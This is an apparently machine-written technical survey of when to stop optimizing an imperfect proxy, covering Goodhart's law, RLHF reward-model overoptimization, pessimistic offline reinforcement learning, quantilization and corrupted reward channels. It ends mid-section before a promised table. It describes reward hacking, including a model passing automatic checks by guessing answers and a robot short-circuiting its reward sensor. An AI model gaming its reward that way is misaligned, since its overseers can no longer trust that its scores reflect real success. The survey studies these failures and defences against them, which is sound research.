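# When to Stop Optimizing an Objective You Only Partly Trust

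## Why a proxy gets less reliable the harder it is optimized

In many optimization problems, the designer can't freely evaluate the objective. A hospital learns whether a treatment policy works only by treating patients, and a language model developer learns whether an answer is good only by asking someone to judge it. The *true objective* is what the designer wants to maximize. The *proxy* is a learned or estimated score that the optimizer maximizes instead because it is easy to compute. Proxies tend to be accurate on ordinary options and less accurate on unusual ones, and optimizing hard for a high score tends to select unusual options. The designer therefore has to decide how far to optimize the proxy before stopping.

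*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from simulated traffic. The designer controls a few autonomous cars among human drivers and wants short commutes. Average vehicle speed looks like a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes under normal driving. When the researchers trained a policy (a rule that assigns actions to situations) to maximize average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flowed freely and average speed rose, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The result was about 25 times as bad as normal driving by the true objective.

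In this example, normal driving is the *reference distribution*, the distribution of options on which the designer knows or assumes the proxy's error is small. A policy that generates those options is the *reference policy*. *Optimization pressure* is how far the chosen distribution of options has moved from the reference distribution towards high proxy scores. *Overoptimization* begins when further gains on the proxy lower the true objective. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the usual pattern for language models, in which true reward first rises with pressure and then falls.

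In its short form, Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, treats the law as a useful warning, not as a theorem about every reward model.

A stopping rule, in the broad sense, is any rule that limits optimization pressure. Halting a training run early is the literal case, but a rule can also cap the number of samples the optimizer chooses from, penalize distance from the reference distribution, or mark down options whose scores are uncertain. Such rules make sense only if some intermediate amount of pressure gives better results than either extreme. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, in one model of a highly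 capable agent with a misspecified objective, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount averts catastrophe and still yields valuable outcomes.

### Three settings

Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed record of past decisions and their results, with no new trials. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) lists clinical trials and online education among the possible uses. Accurate simulators of patients and students are hard to build, and experiments on real ones can do harm, so the learner works from logs of normal operations. The true objective is the total reward that a new policy would collect, and the proxy is an estimate of that total from the logs. The reference policy is the one that produced the logs. If doctors never gave a certain drug to patients with a certain condition, any estimate of the drug's effect on them is extrapolation.

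In Bayesian optimization the optimizer can query the true objective, but each query takes substantial resources and the answer is often noisy. The method uses a statistical model of the objective, the *surrogate*, as a proxy that takes far fewer resources to evaluate. According to *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the most common surrogate is a Gaussian process, which gives a distribution over the possible values at each untested input. An *acquisition function* then scores how useful a query would be at each input. The optimizer queries the input with the highest score, updates the surrogate and repeats. In *Work While They Sleep* (2026), the loop ends when the evaluation budget runs out. The tutorial *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025) allows any stopping criterion chosen in advance. Bayesian optimization has no reference policy in the ordinary sense, but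 inputs close to past queries play a similar part because the surrogate is usually most accurate there. The main difference from the hospital's logs is that the optimizer can check a suspicious peak with one more query.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure for tuning language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reference policy, typically a model already fine-tuned on example answers, produces pairs of responses to each prompt, and annotators mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a *reward model* r to these judgments, assuming that an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). They then tune the language model to produce responses that score highly under r. As tuning proceeds, the responses drift away from those the annotators compared,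 and the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. Replacing the annotators does not remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts AI judges and automatic checks such as unit tests as proxies too. An automatic check can confirm a final answer without detecting that the model guessed it.

### Small on average, large at the top

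Suppose there are 1,000 options, all equally likely under the reference distribution, with proxy scores of 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1.000. Suppose also that the average absolute difference between proxy score and true value is at most 0.01. A random draw is then quite safe, because the average proxy score is 0.5005 and so the average true value is at least 0.4905.

Choosing the top-scoring option can go badly even when the proxy's average error is small. An average error of 0.01 over 1,000 options allows a total error of 10, and all of it could fall on one option. If the proxy overrates the option with score 1.000 by that full amount, the option's true value is −9. A random check of 100 options would probably miss the error, because it has only a one-in-ten chance of including that option.

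A limit on how bad an option can be gives only partial protection. If no option is worth less than zero, the proxy can overrate the top option by at most 1, but the same total error of 10 is enough to make the ten highest-scoring options worthless, because their scores add up to 9.955.

This is a worst case, not a forecast. But even when a proxy's errors average out to zero, overrated options collect at the top of its ranking, because overrating an option moves it up. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

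Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They take a finite set of states with values between 0 and 1, and suppose the designer can ensure only that the proxy disagrees with the true objective on at most a fraction β of the states. They call a proxy catastrophic if unlimited optimization of it drives the expected true value down to its minimum. If the states are not all equally good and none has the perfect value of 1, a catastrophic proxy can satisfy the designer's condition exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, which means one wrong score is enough. If some states are perfect and the true objective takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong on at least one more state than the number of perfect ones.

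The paper's example is a railway junction with four switch settings, whose true values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last setting causes a collision. The proxy gives the first three settings their true values but scores the collision at 1.0. If all four settings are equally likely, the expected true value is 0.5. If the optimizer chooses each setting with probability proportional to e^(k × proxy score), where k is the optimizing power, the expected true value falls to about 0.26 at k = 10 and approaches zero as k grows.

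### Measuring pressure

Option x has probability ρ(x) under the reference distribution and π(x) under the optimizer's final distribution. The ratio w(x) = π(x)/ρ(x) gives how many times as likely x is under the optimizer's distribution as under the reference. Three common measures of the distance between the two distributions use this ratio.

The *KL divergence* is the average of its logarithm under π:

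KL = Σ π(x) ln w(x)

The *chi-squared divergence* is the average squared departure of the ratio from 1 under ρ:

χ² = Σ ρ(x) (w(x) − 1)²

The *coverage coefficient* is the average under π of the ratio itself:

C = Σ π(x) w(x) = Σ ρ(x) w(x)² = 1 + χ²

The last equality follows from multiplying out the square, since the average of w under ρ is always 1. Despite its name, a large coverage coefficient means the reference distribution covers the policy badly. Conventions vary between papers. Huang, Zhan and colleagues put a factor of one half in front of the chi-squared divergence, while *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses "coverage coefficient" for the square root of C.

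Here are the three measures for four ways of choosing among the 1,000 options:

| How the optimizer chooses | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| At random from the top 100 | 2.30 | 9 | 10 |
| The top option with probability 0.432, otherwise at random from the rest | 2.30 | 186 | 187 |
| Always the top option | 6.91 | 999 | 1,000 |

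The two middle rows have the same KL divergence, but their coverage coefficients differ by a factor of almost 19. In the third row, the optimizer picks the top option 432 times as often as the reference distribution does, but the logarithm of 432 is only about 6.1. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the KL penalty on an option rises linearly with the logarithm of this ratio, while the chi-squared penalty rises exponentially. A cap on KL divergence can therefore allow a policy that picks one rare option far more often than the reference distribution does.

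Ratios also multiply over a sequence of decisions. Jiang and Xie show that if the ratio for a single action can be as large as c, the ratio for a sequence of H actions can reach c to the power H. With c = 2 and twenty actions, that is about a million. Many methods for sequential problems therefore compare how often two policies visit each state-action pair rather than how often they produce each complete sequence.

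### The coverage inequality

The coverage coefficient matters because it links the error that designers can hope to measure, under the reference distribution, to the error they will actually meet under the optimized policy. Let e(x) be the proxy score of option x minus its true value. The average error under the optimized policy is

Σ π(x) e(x) = Σ ρ(x) w(x) e(x)

The right-hand side is an average under the reference distribution, with each error weighted by the ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares:

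|Σ ρ(x) w(x) e(x)| ≤ √(Σ ρ(x) w(x)²) × √(Σ ρ(x) e(x)²)

The sum under the first root is the coverage coefficient, and the sum under the second is the mean squared error under the reference distribution. So

|average error under π| ≤ √(C × mean squared error under ρ)

Tang and colleagues prove this bound for RLHF, where ρ is the reward model's training distribution of prompts and responses. They also show that the square root of C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. A reward model can therefore become unreliable because users ask new kinds of questions, even if developers limit optimization pressure.

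In the running example, suppose the top option has an error of 10 and the others have none. The mean squared error is then 100/1,000, or 0.1. For an optimizer that always takes the top option, the bound is √(1,000 × 0.1) = 10, which equals the actual error. But the bound can be loose. For a random draw from the top 100 options, it is 1, while the actual average error is 0.1. If every option instead has an error of 0.01, the mean squared error is 0.0001 and the bound for the top option is about 0.32, about thirty times the actual error.

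An average absolute error of 0.01 is thus compatible with a mean squared error anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1, so a designer who knows only the average absolute error cannot apply the inequality directly. That designer can instead use a companion bound, under which the average error under π is at most the largest ratio times the average absolute error under ρ. The largest ratio is 10 for the top 100 options, which gives a bound of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and 1,000 for the top option alone, which gives 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

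### What a guarantee is

A guarantee for a stopping rule is a bound on true value that holds under a stated assumption about the proxy's error. The coverage inequality gives a simple example. If the mean squared error under the reference distribution is at most a known number ε, a policy's true value is at least its average proxy score minus √(Cε). Laidlaw and colleagues assume a known positive correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and derive a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Their bound falls as the chi-squared divergence grows. Many results instead bound *regret*, the shortfall in true value relative to the optimum or a stated comparison policy.

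Some of this loss is unavoidable. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) considers any algorithm that chooses a response using a reward model and a reference policy. It shows that for every coverage level C from 16 up to the highest the reference policy permits, there is a problem on which the algorithm's regret against a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C is at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error). Better algorithms can reduce the loss on easier problems, but none can improve on this worst-case rate by more than a constant factor.

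All these bounds require that the policy never choose an option that has zero probability under the reference distribution, because the ratio for such an option is infinite. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that assuming a correlation under the reference policy does not constrain the true reward of actions that policy never takes, so the worst case for those actions is arbitrarily bad.

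## Lower confidence bounds in offline reinforcement learning

If a designer can bound the proxy's error on each option, they can guard against that error by subtracting the bound from the option's score and maximizing the result. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning call this *pessimism*. The learner estimates each candidate policy's value from logged data, subtracts a margin that is larger where there is less relevant data, and picks the policy with the highest result. This result is a *lower confidence bound*, which means that the true value lies above it with high probability if the margins are right. The optimizer still runs to completion, but it chooses a rarely tried option over a better-tested one only if the option's estimated advantage exceeds the difference in their margins.

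### Five trials against a thousand

Suppose option A succeeded in 600 of 1,000 logged trials and option B in 5 of 5. A *greedy* rule, which picks the highest estimate, picks B. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the average of n independent trials lies within

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2n))

of the true mean with probability at least 95%. Using this as the margin gives:

| Option | Trials | Observed mean | Margin | Lower bound |
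|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.600 | 0.043 | 0.557 |
| B | 5 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.393 |

The pessimistic rule picks A although B has the higher observed mean. Ten successes in ten trials would raise B's bound to 0.571 and reverse the choice.

B may well be the better option. If every success rate for B was equally likely beforehand, five successes in five trials make it about 95% probable that B's rate exceeds 0.6, and a Bayesian learner would choose B. The case for pessimism is clearer when many options have been tried only a few times. If 100 options each have a true success rate of 0.5 and are tried five times, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 96%, and the greedy rule would prefer that option to A.

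With many options, the margins have to hold for all of them at once, but this adds little to the margin of a well-tested option. For 101 options, it is enough to replace 2/0.05 with 202/0.05 in the formula, which raises A's margin from 0.043 to 0.064.

More data does not necessarily fix the greedy rule. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two options whose true means are 1 and 0. Each trial adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The logs contain N − 1 trials of the better option and one trial of the worse option. However large N is, the greedy rule loses at least 0.075 on average, because the single trial of the worse option comes out above 1 about 16% of the time. The pessimistic rule picks the better option with high probability once N is large.

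### Why only one margin remains

Let V(π) be the true value of policy π, b(π) its margin, and L(π) its estimated value minus the margin. Let p be the policy with the highest L, and c any policy chosen for comparison. The regret of p against c splits into three terms, as Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓ_p Confidence Sets*, show for the case where c is the optimal policy:

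V(c) − V(p) = [V(c) − L(c)] + [L(c) − L(p)] + [L(p) − V(p)]

Suppose every estimate lies within its margin of the true value. Then V(c) − L(c) is at most 2b(c), since the estimate for c can be too low by b(c) and the rule subtracts b(c) again. L(c) − L(p) cannot be positive, because p has the highest L. L(p) − V(p) cannot be positive either, because L(p) is a lower bound on V(p). So

V(c) − V(p) ≤ 2b(c)

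The bound does not depend on the margins on p or on any of the other policies. In the example, the regret against A is at most 2 × 0.043 = 0.086. The bound against B is 1.21, which is useless because success rates lie between 0 and 1.

The greedy rule uses the plain estimate in place of L. The error on c contributes at most b(c), half as much as before. But the error on p can now contribute as much as b(p), and the optimizer's curse makes an overestimate of p likely. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this "spurious correlation", because the same data determine both the errors and the choice. A guarantee for the greedy rule therefore needs small errors on every policy it might choose.

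Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a similar bound for any proxy in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. Underestimates do little harm as long as at least one good option is not underestimated by much, but a single large overestimate can cause large regret. They expect overestimates to be common in practice, because bad policies far outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them.

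Buckman and colleagues also consider subtracting only a fraction α of the margin. If c is the optimal policy, their regret bound becomes (1 + α) times the margin on c plus (1 − α) times the largest margin on any policy. With the margins from the example and A as the better option, the bound falls from 0.65 at α = 0 to 0.086 at α = 1. It never rises with α, because the margin on c cannot exceed the largest margin. They nevertheless expect the best α to lie between 0 and 1 in general. A worst-case bound cannot show whether they are right, because it does not account for the good but thinly tested options that a full margin rejects.

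*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) extends the argument from maximizing an average to a class of risk measures computed from the whole distribution of outcomes. Again, the only error that enters the bound is the error on the optimal policy.

### Pessimistic value iteration

In a sequential problem, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of whatever follows. If the learner overrates a late decision, it will also overrate the earlier decisions that lead there. Jin, Yang and Wang therefore subtract a margin at every step. Their algorithm, *pessimistic value iteration*, handles episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. It starts at the last step and works backwards. At step h it does the following:

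1. For each state and action, estimate the immediate reward plus the average lower bound of the next state.
2. Subtract the margin for that state and action.
3. Cut the result off at zero from below and at H − h + 1, the largest reward still obtainable, from above.
4. In each state, pick the action with the highest result, and record that result as the state's lower bound.

Suppose a first decision leads either to a clinic that offers only option A or to one that offers only option B. The backward pass gives the clinics lower bounds of 0.557 and 0.393. To make the first decision, the algorithm compares these two numbers after subtracting the margin for each first choice. Having little data on B therefore also lowers the estimated value of the earlier choice that leads to B.

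The margins must be large enough that, with high probability, the estimate in item 1 is within the margin of its correct value for all states, actions and steps at once. The regret is then at most twice the sum, over the H steps, of the average margin under the optimal policy. This average includes only the margins at states and actions that the optimal policy would visit.

When states and actions fit in a table, a suitable margin shrinks with the square root of the number of times the logs contain the pair. For larger problems, Jin, Yang and Wang assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of d features φ of the state and action. They fit the estimates by regularized least squares and set the margin to

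β √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)

where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the logged data, and β is proportional to d × H apart from a logarithmic factor. The margin is large for combinations of features that rarely occur in the logs.

Sharper margins use the variance of the outcomes. Chen and colleagues compare a margin based only on the range of possible values with one based on the estimated variance of the next state's value, and only the latter attains the best possible worst-case sample size. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use such a margin to derive a regret bound for each individual problem. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, it is the sum over steps, states and actions of

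(optimal policy's visit probability) × √(variance / (n × logging policy's visit probability))

where n is the number of logged episodes. In a fully deterministic system the variance is zero, and regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Another way to construct lower bounds is to collect all the models consistent with the data into a *confidence set* and score each policy by its lowest value under any model in the set. The shape of the set affects the regret bound. For linear rewards, Li and colleagues show that a set built from the largest error in any (rescaled) coordinate has a regret bound at least as good, up to logarithmic factors, as one built from the usual sum of squared errors.

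The learner also has to take the worst case separately for each policy. Suppose action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0 under one plausible model, while x is worth 0.98 and y is worth 0.99 under another. The worst values are 0.98 for x and 0 for y, so the learner should pick x. Some algorithms instead find the model whose best action is worth least and act optimally for it. Here that is the second model, so they pick y and get 0 instead of 1 if the first model is true. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives an example of this kind and derives a more robust decision rule.

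### Covering one good policy

Many earlier analyses required the logs to cover every policy the learner might consider. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require coverage of the optimal policy only. They measure it by C*, the largest ratio of the optimal policy's visit probability to that of the logs over all states and actions. In a one-step choice among A options, C* is one divided by the best option's share of the logs, which is the coverage coefficient of a policy that always takes that option. They prove a bound for the pessimistic rule that Chen and colleagues state, for noise with a standard deviation of 1, as

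regret ≤ 4 √(C* ln(4A/δ) / N)

with probability at least 1 − δ, once N is at least 8C* ln(2/δ). If the best of ten options makes up half of 10,000 logged trials, regret is at most about 0.15 with 95% probability. The learner does not need to know C*, and it makes no difference how often the logs contain the other nine options.

If the logs barely cover the optimal policy, C* is huge and the bound is useless, but we can compare the rule with a different policy. Jiang and Xie point out that the rule still competes with any reasonably good option that has a small margin. In *Policy learning "without" overlap*, Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022) prove that, for every policy in the class, the rule's regret against the optimum is at most that policy's shortfall plus twice its margin.

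The setting is treatment choice. The logs record each patient's characteristics, treatment and outcome, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner also knows the *propensity*, the probability with which the logging policy gave each treatment to each kind of patient. To estimate a new policy's value, the learner takes the patients whose logged treatment matches the policy's recommendation and divides each outcome by the propensity of that treatment. (The full method also uses predicted outcomes to reduce noise.) Dividing by a small propensity makes the estimate noisy, so the margin grows with the inverse propensities of the treatments the policy recommends.

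Earlier guarantees for greedy rules assumed *uniform overlap*, a minimum propensity for every treatment and every kind of patient. Jin, Ren and colleagues assume a minimum propensity g only for the treatments that the optimal policy recommends. With T patients, their regret bound is of order √(D/(gT)) up to logarithmic factors, where D is the Natarajan dimension, a measure of how rich the class of policies is. If the optimal treatments always have a propensity of at least 0.5 but some inferior treatment has a propensity of 0.001, the corresponding greedy bound is √500, or about 22, times as large.

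They also prove a matching lower bound. If D/(gT) is at most 1.5, then for any learning method there is a problem with minimum propensity g on which the average regret is at least 0.12 √(D/(gT)). Both results extend to logs from an adaptive experiment that assigns seemingly poor treatments less and less often. If the propensity of the optimal treatments for patient t falls no faster than t^(−γ), with γ between 0 and 1, the best possible regret is of order √(D/T^(1−γ)), and the pessimistic rule achieves it up to logarithmic factors.

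Jin, Yang and Wang prove a lower bound for sequential problems with linear features. They sum the uncertainty √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) along the optimal policy's path and show that, for any algorithm, there is a problem on which the average ratio of regret to this sum is at least a fixed constant. Their upper bound on regret is 2β times the same sum, so the two bounds differ by a factor that grows with d and H.

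Pessimism is not always the best choice, even when coverage is good. If C* is below 2 in a one-step problem, the best option makes up more than half of the logs. If this is known in advance, a learner can pick the most frequent option. When the best option's share is 80%, the chance that it is not the most frequent in 100 logged trials is less than one in a billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule cannot match this rate unless the range of C* is known. With two or more contexts, such as different kinds of patients, they find that the pessimistic rule is optimal over the whole range of C*, apart from logarithmic factors.

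In large problems the learner also needs a class of functions that can represent the relevant values. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, coverage of one policy is enough for linear function classes with *Bellman completeness*, meaning that applying one backward step to any function in the class gives another function in the class. Representing the value function of a single policy is not enough, even under other favourable conditions.

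### Optimism is also minimax optimal

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls optimism counterproductive in offline learning because it overrates actions that the learner has no chance to test. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, show that the usual worst-case criterion does not support this view. They study k options, where the logs contain n_i trials of option i, and rules that pick the option with the highest value of

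observed mean + α/√n_i

A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, a positive α makes it optimistic, and α = 0 gives the greedy rule. Xiao and colleagues hold the numbers of trials fixed and consider the worst case over all possible true means between 0 and 1. Let n_min be the smallest number of trials and β = √(2 ln(k/δ)), for a suitably small δ. Every rule with α between −β and β has an average regret of at most 12 √(ln(k/δ)/n_min), and no rule can guarantee less than a constant times 1/√n_min. The pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules in this range are therefore all minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors.

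The upper bound holds because, with high probability, every observed mean lies within β/√n_i of the true mean, and the adjustment moves the score by at most another β/√n_i. Every score is therefore within 2β/√n_min of the true mean. If each score is wrong by at most e, the option with the highest score has a true mean at most 2e below the best, so the loss here is at most 4β/√n_min. For the lower bound, suppose the least-tried option is either better or worse than a known alternative by about 1/√n_min. The data cannot reliably distinguish the two cases, so any rule will often be wrong in at least one of them.

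These results are consistent with the lower bounds in the previous subsection, which are for the worst case only among problems where the logs cover the optimal policy to a stated degree. Xiao and colleagues also include problems where the best option barely appears in the logs, and pessimism does badly on those.

The three rules behave differently on individual problems. Pessimism does well if the logs contain many trials of at least one good option. Optimism does well if the logs contain many trials of every option worse than some good one, because it can then eliminate the bad options. In simulations with 100 options, pessimism had the lowest regret when the logs favoured the best or the tenth-best option, and optimism had the lowest regret when the logs contained very few trials of the best options.

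The condition for pessimism is easier to meet. Suppose five of ten options, chosen at random, have practically unlimited trials and the other five have one each. Xiao and colleagues prove that their regret bound for pessimism is lower than their bound for optimism in at least 251 of the 252 ways to choose the five. The only possible exception is when the five well-tested options are the five worst. With only two options, each rule has the better bound in half of the cases.

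No rule can come close to the best achievable regret on every problem. With two options, a rule biased towards option 1 almost never errs when option 1 is better, but it does badly when option 2 is better. Xiao and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is a problem on which its regret exceeds that of a suitably biased minimax optimal rule by a factor that grows exponentially with √n_min.

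To distinguish the pessimistic rule from the others, they divide the regret on each problem by the problem's difficulty, measured as the average error a good estimator would make on the best option's value, given which option is best. For the pessimistic rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of trials. For the greedy and optimistic rules, the ratio grows beyond any such limit on some sequences of datasets.

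The new criterion favours pessimism because it allows large regret on problems where the best option's value is hard to estimate. It suits logs from a competent decision-maker, who will usually have tried good options often. But if doctors have avoided a drug only because it was new or expensive, the lack of data on it is no evidence against it. A pessimistic learner is likely to reject the drug even if it is the best option, and the criterion allows that mistake.

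### When the margin is wrong

All the guarantees for pessimism assume that the true value lies within the margin. A wrong model class can break this assumption without any visible sign. Suppose 10,000 patients received a drug, 2,000 at each dose from 1 to 5 units, and the learner fits a straight line to their responses. The standard error of the line's prediction at 10 units is only about 5% of the standard deviation of a single response. If the drug is toxic at 10 units, the prediction is badly wrong despite the small margin, and more patients at the same five doses would make the margin even smaller.

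The method of Jin, Ren and colleagues avoids this problem because its margins depend on known propensities, not on a model of the outcome. They leave estimated propensities to future work, which they expect to be hard because actions with tiny propensities rarely appear in the data. They also assume that the logged choice of treatment depends only on recorded information. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked healthier in ways the logs omit, the estimates would be biased no matter how many patients there were. The margins don't account for this bias, or for bias from a recorded reward that is a flawed proxy, because they measure only sampling error.

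Uncertainty estimates can also be too small where there are no data. For a state and action that the logs never contain, Chen and colleagues set the margin so high that the lower bound is zero. Neural networks have no such safeguard, and the networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction far from the training data. If a faulty method gave option B a margin of 0.05, B's lower bound would be 0.95 and the rule would pick B. In general, if the error on a policy can exceed its margin by up to u, the bound on regret becomes 2b(c) + u(c) + u(p). This bound again depends on the chosen policy's error, through u(p), and the optimizer tends to choose policies for which u(p) is large.

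Widening every margin gives some protection, but it pushes the learner towards the options that appear most often in the logs. Suppose the clinic also has an option B with 4,500 successes in 10,000 trials. With the original margins, B's lower bound is 0.436, well below A's 0.557. If the designer multiplies all margins by ten, B's bound falls to 0.314 and A's to 0.171, so the rule picks B, even though B succeeds 45% of the time and A succeeds 60% of the time.

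## Quantilization: sampling from the top fraction of trusted options

Lower confidence bounds require a margin for every option. A designer who knows only the proxy's average error doesn't know which options it overrates, but can still keep the optimizer from concentrating on any one of them. A *quantilizer* does this by ranking the options by proxy score and drawing at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution. With q = 1 it draws from the whole reference distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the options in that distribution.

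Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule in a 2016 workshop paper. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of the work, the reference distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. In one of Taylor's examples, an AI system has to make money on the stock market, but its objective leaves out the harm of a market crash. Human traders rarely crash the market, so a quantilizer based on their behaviour would rarely crash it either, unless q is very small.

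### The bound on cost

To find the cutoff, go down the ranking and add up reference probabilities until the total reaches q. Every option above the cutoff gets probability ρ(x)/q, and every option below it gets zero. If the option at the cutoff would take the total past q, only the part that fits counts. So for every option

π(x) ≤ ρ(x)/q

Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as a harm that the proxy omits. Multiplying both sides by c(x) and summing over the options gives

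Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ ρ(x) c(x)

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is or which options incur it.

No rule with the same protection has a higher average proxy score than the quantilizer. If a rule gives some option more than 1/q times its reference probability, and only that option causes harm, the expected harm is more than 1/q times its level under the reference distribution. A rule that protects against every possible harm must therefore keep every option within this limit. The quantilizer gives the highest-scoring options as much probability as the limit allows.

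### The best guarantee from an average error

Suppose the designer knows that the proxy's average absolute error under the reference distribution is at most k, and nothing else about the error. A *maximin* policy is one whose worst possible true value is as high as possible. Let s(x) be the proxy score and W the largest ratio π(x)/ρ(x). By the companion bound to the coverage inequality, the average error under π is at most kW. It reaches this limit when the whole error falls on the option with the largest ratio. The worst true value of π is therefore

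Σ π(x) s(x) − kW

For any given W, the quantilizer with q = 1/W has the highest average proxy score, so some quantilizer is always a maximin policy. Only q remains to be chosen. If G(q) is the average proxy score of the top fraction q, the designer should maximize

G(q) − k/q

To find the best cutoff, the designer can move down the ranking and add options until the next one scores below the current guarantee. To calculate the guarantee, the designer weights each included option's score by its reference probability, sums the results, subtracts k, and divides by the options' total reference probability. Adding an option therefore raises the guarantee whenever that option scores above it.

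Even the best guarantee may be worse than doing nothing. If doing nothing is worth zero, the designer should act only if some value of q gives a positive guarantee. Acting half the time only halves the guarantee, so it can't make a negative one positive.

In the running example of 1,000 options, k is 0.01:

| Draw from the top | q | Average proxy score | Largest average overestimate | Guaranteed true value |
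|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.0000 | 10 | −9 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.9955 | 1 | −0.0045 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9505 | 0.1 | 0.8505 |
| 141 | 0.141 | 0.9300 | 0.0709 | 0.8591 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.7505 | 0.02 | 0.7305 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5005 | 0.01 | 0.4905 |

The guarantee is about 1 − q/2 − 0.01/q, which peaks at about 0.86 when q is the square root of 0.02, or about 0.14. The 142nd option scores 0.859, just below the guarantee for the top 141, so the search stops at 141. If the proxy is accurate, sampling from the top 141 gives an expected score 0.07 lower than taking the top option.

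For other values of the average error k, the best q in this example is about √(2k), and the guarantee is about 1 − √(2k). An average error of 0.1 gives q = 0.45 and a guarantee of 0.55. If the average error is above 0.5, no value of q gives a positive guarantee, and doing nothing is better.

The random draw matters as much as the cutoff. The 71st option has a score of 0.930, the same as the average of the top 141, but a policy that always picks it guarantees only 0.93 − 10 = −9.07, because the whole error could fall on that option. If errors were unrelated to the ranking, this policy and a random draw from the top 141 would do equally well on average. Randomizing helps only in the worst case, where the errors fall on the options the optimizer picks. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that with a continuous range of options, any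 rule that picks a single option has no guarantee, including rules that pick the option with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human demonstrations.

### Corrupted rewards

A house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses quantilization to guard against such errors. The paper assumes that at most m of the S states have a false reward and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. It also assumes that high rewards are common, meaning that for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. The agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

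At least (1 − δ)S states pass this threshold and at most m of them are corrupt, so the average true reward per step is at least

δ × (1 − m/((1 − δ)S))

If m of the S states are corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √(m/S), which guarantees an average reward of at least (1 − √(m/S))² per step. With 0.1% of the states corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step out of a possible 1. Everitt and colleagues show that under the same assumptions, an ordinary reinforcement learner can lose almost all the available reward, and so can a Bayesian agent that knows rewards may be corrupt.

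The guarantee depends on what the agent samples from. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others all lead to the same corrupt state. Choosing an action at random leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, while choosing between the two states at random leads there half the time. Sampling whole policies has the same problem, because many of them may get their reward from one corrupt state. For the general case, Everitt and colleagues therefore define an agent that samples from policies supported by separate sets of states. They offer it for theoretical purposes only, since it has to estimate the value of every stationary policy.

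They also tested the simpler agent on a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs, as a range across the three thresholds they tried (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). The last column gives the expected reward of choosing uniformly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

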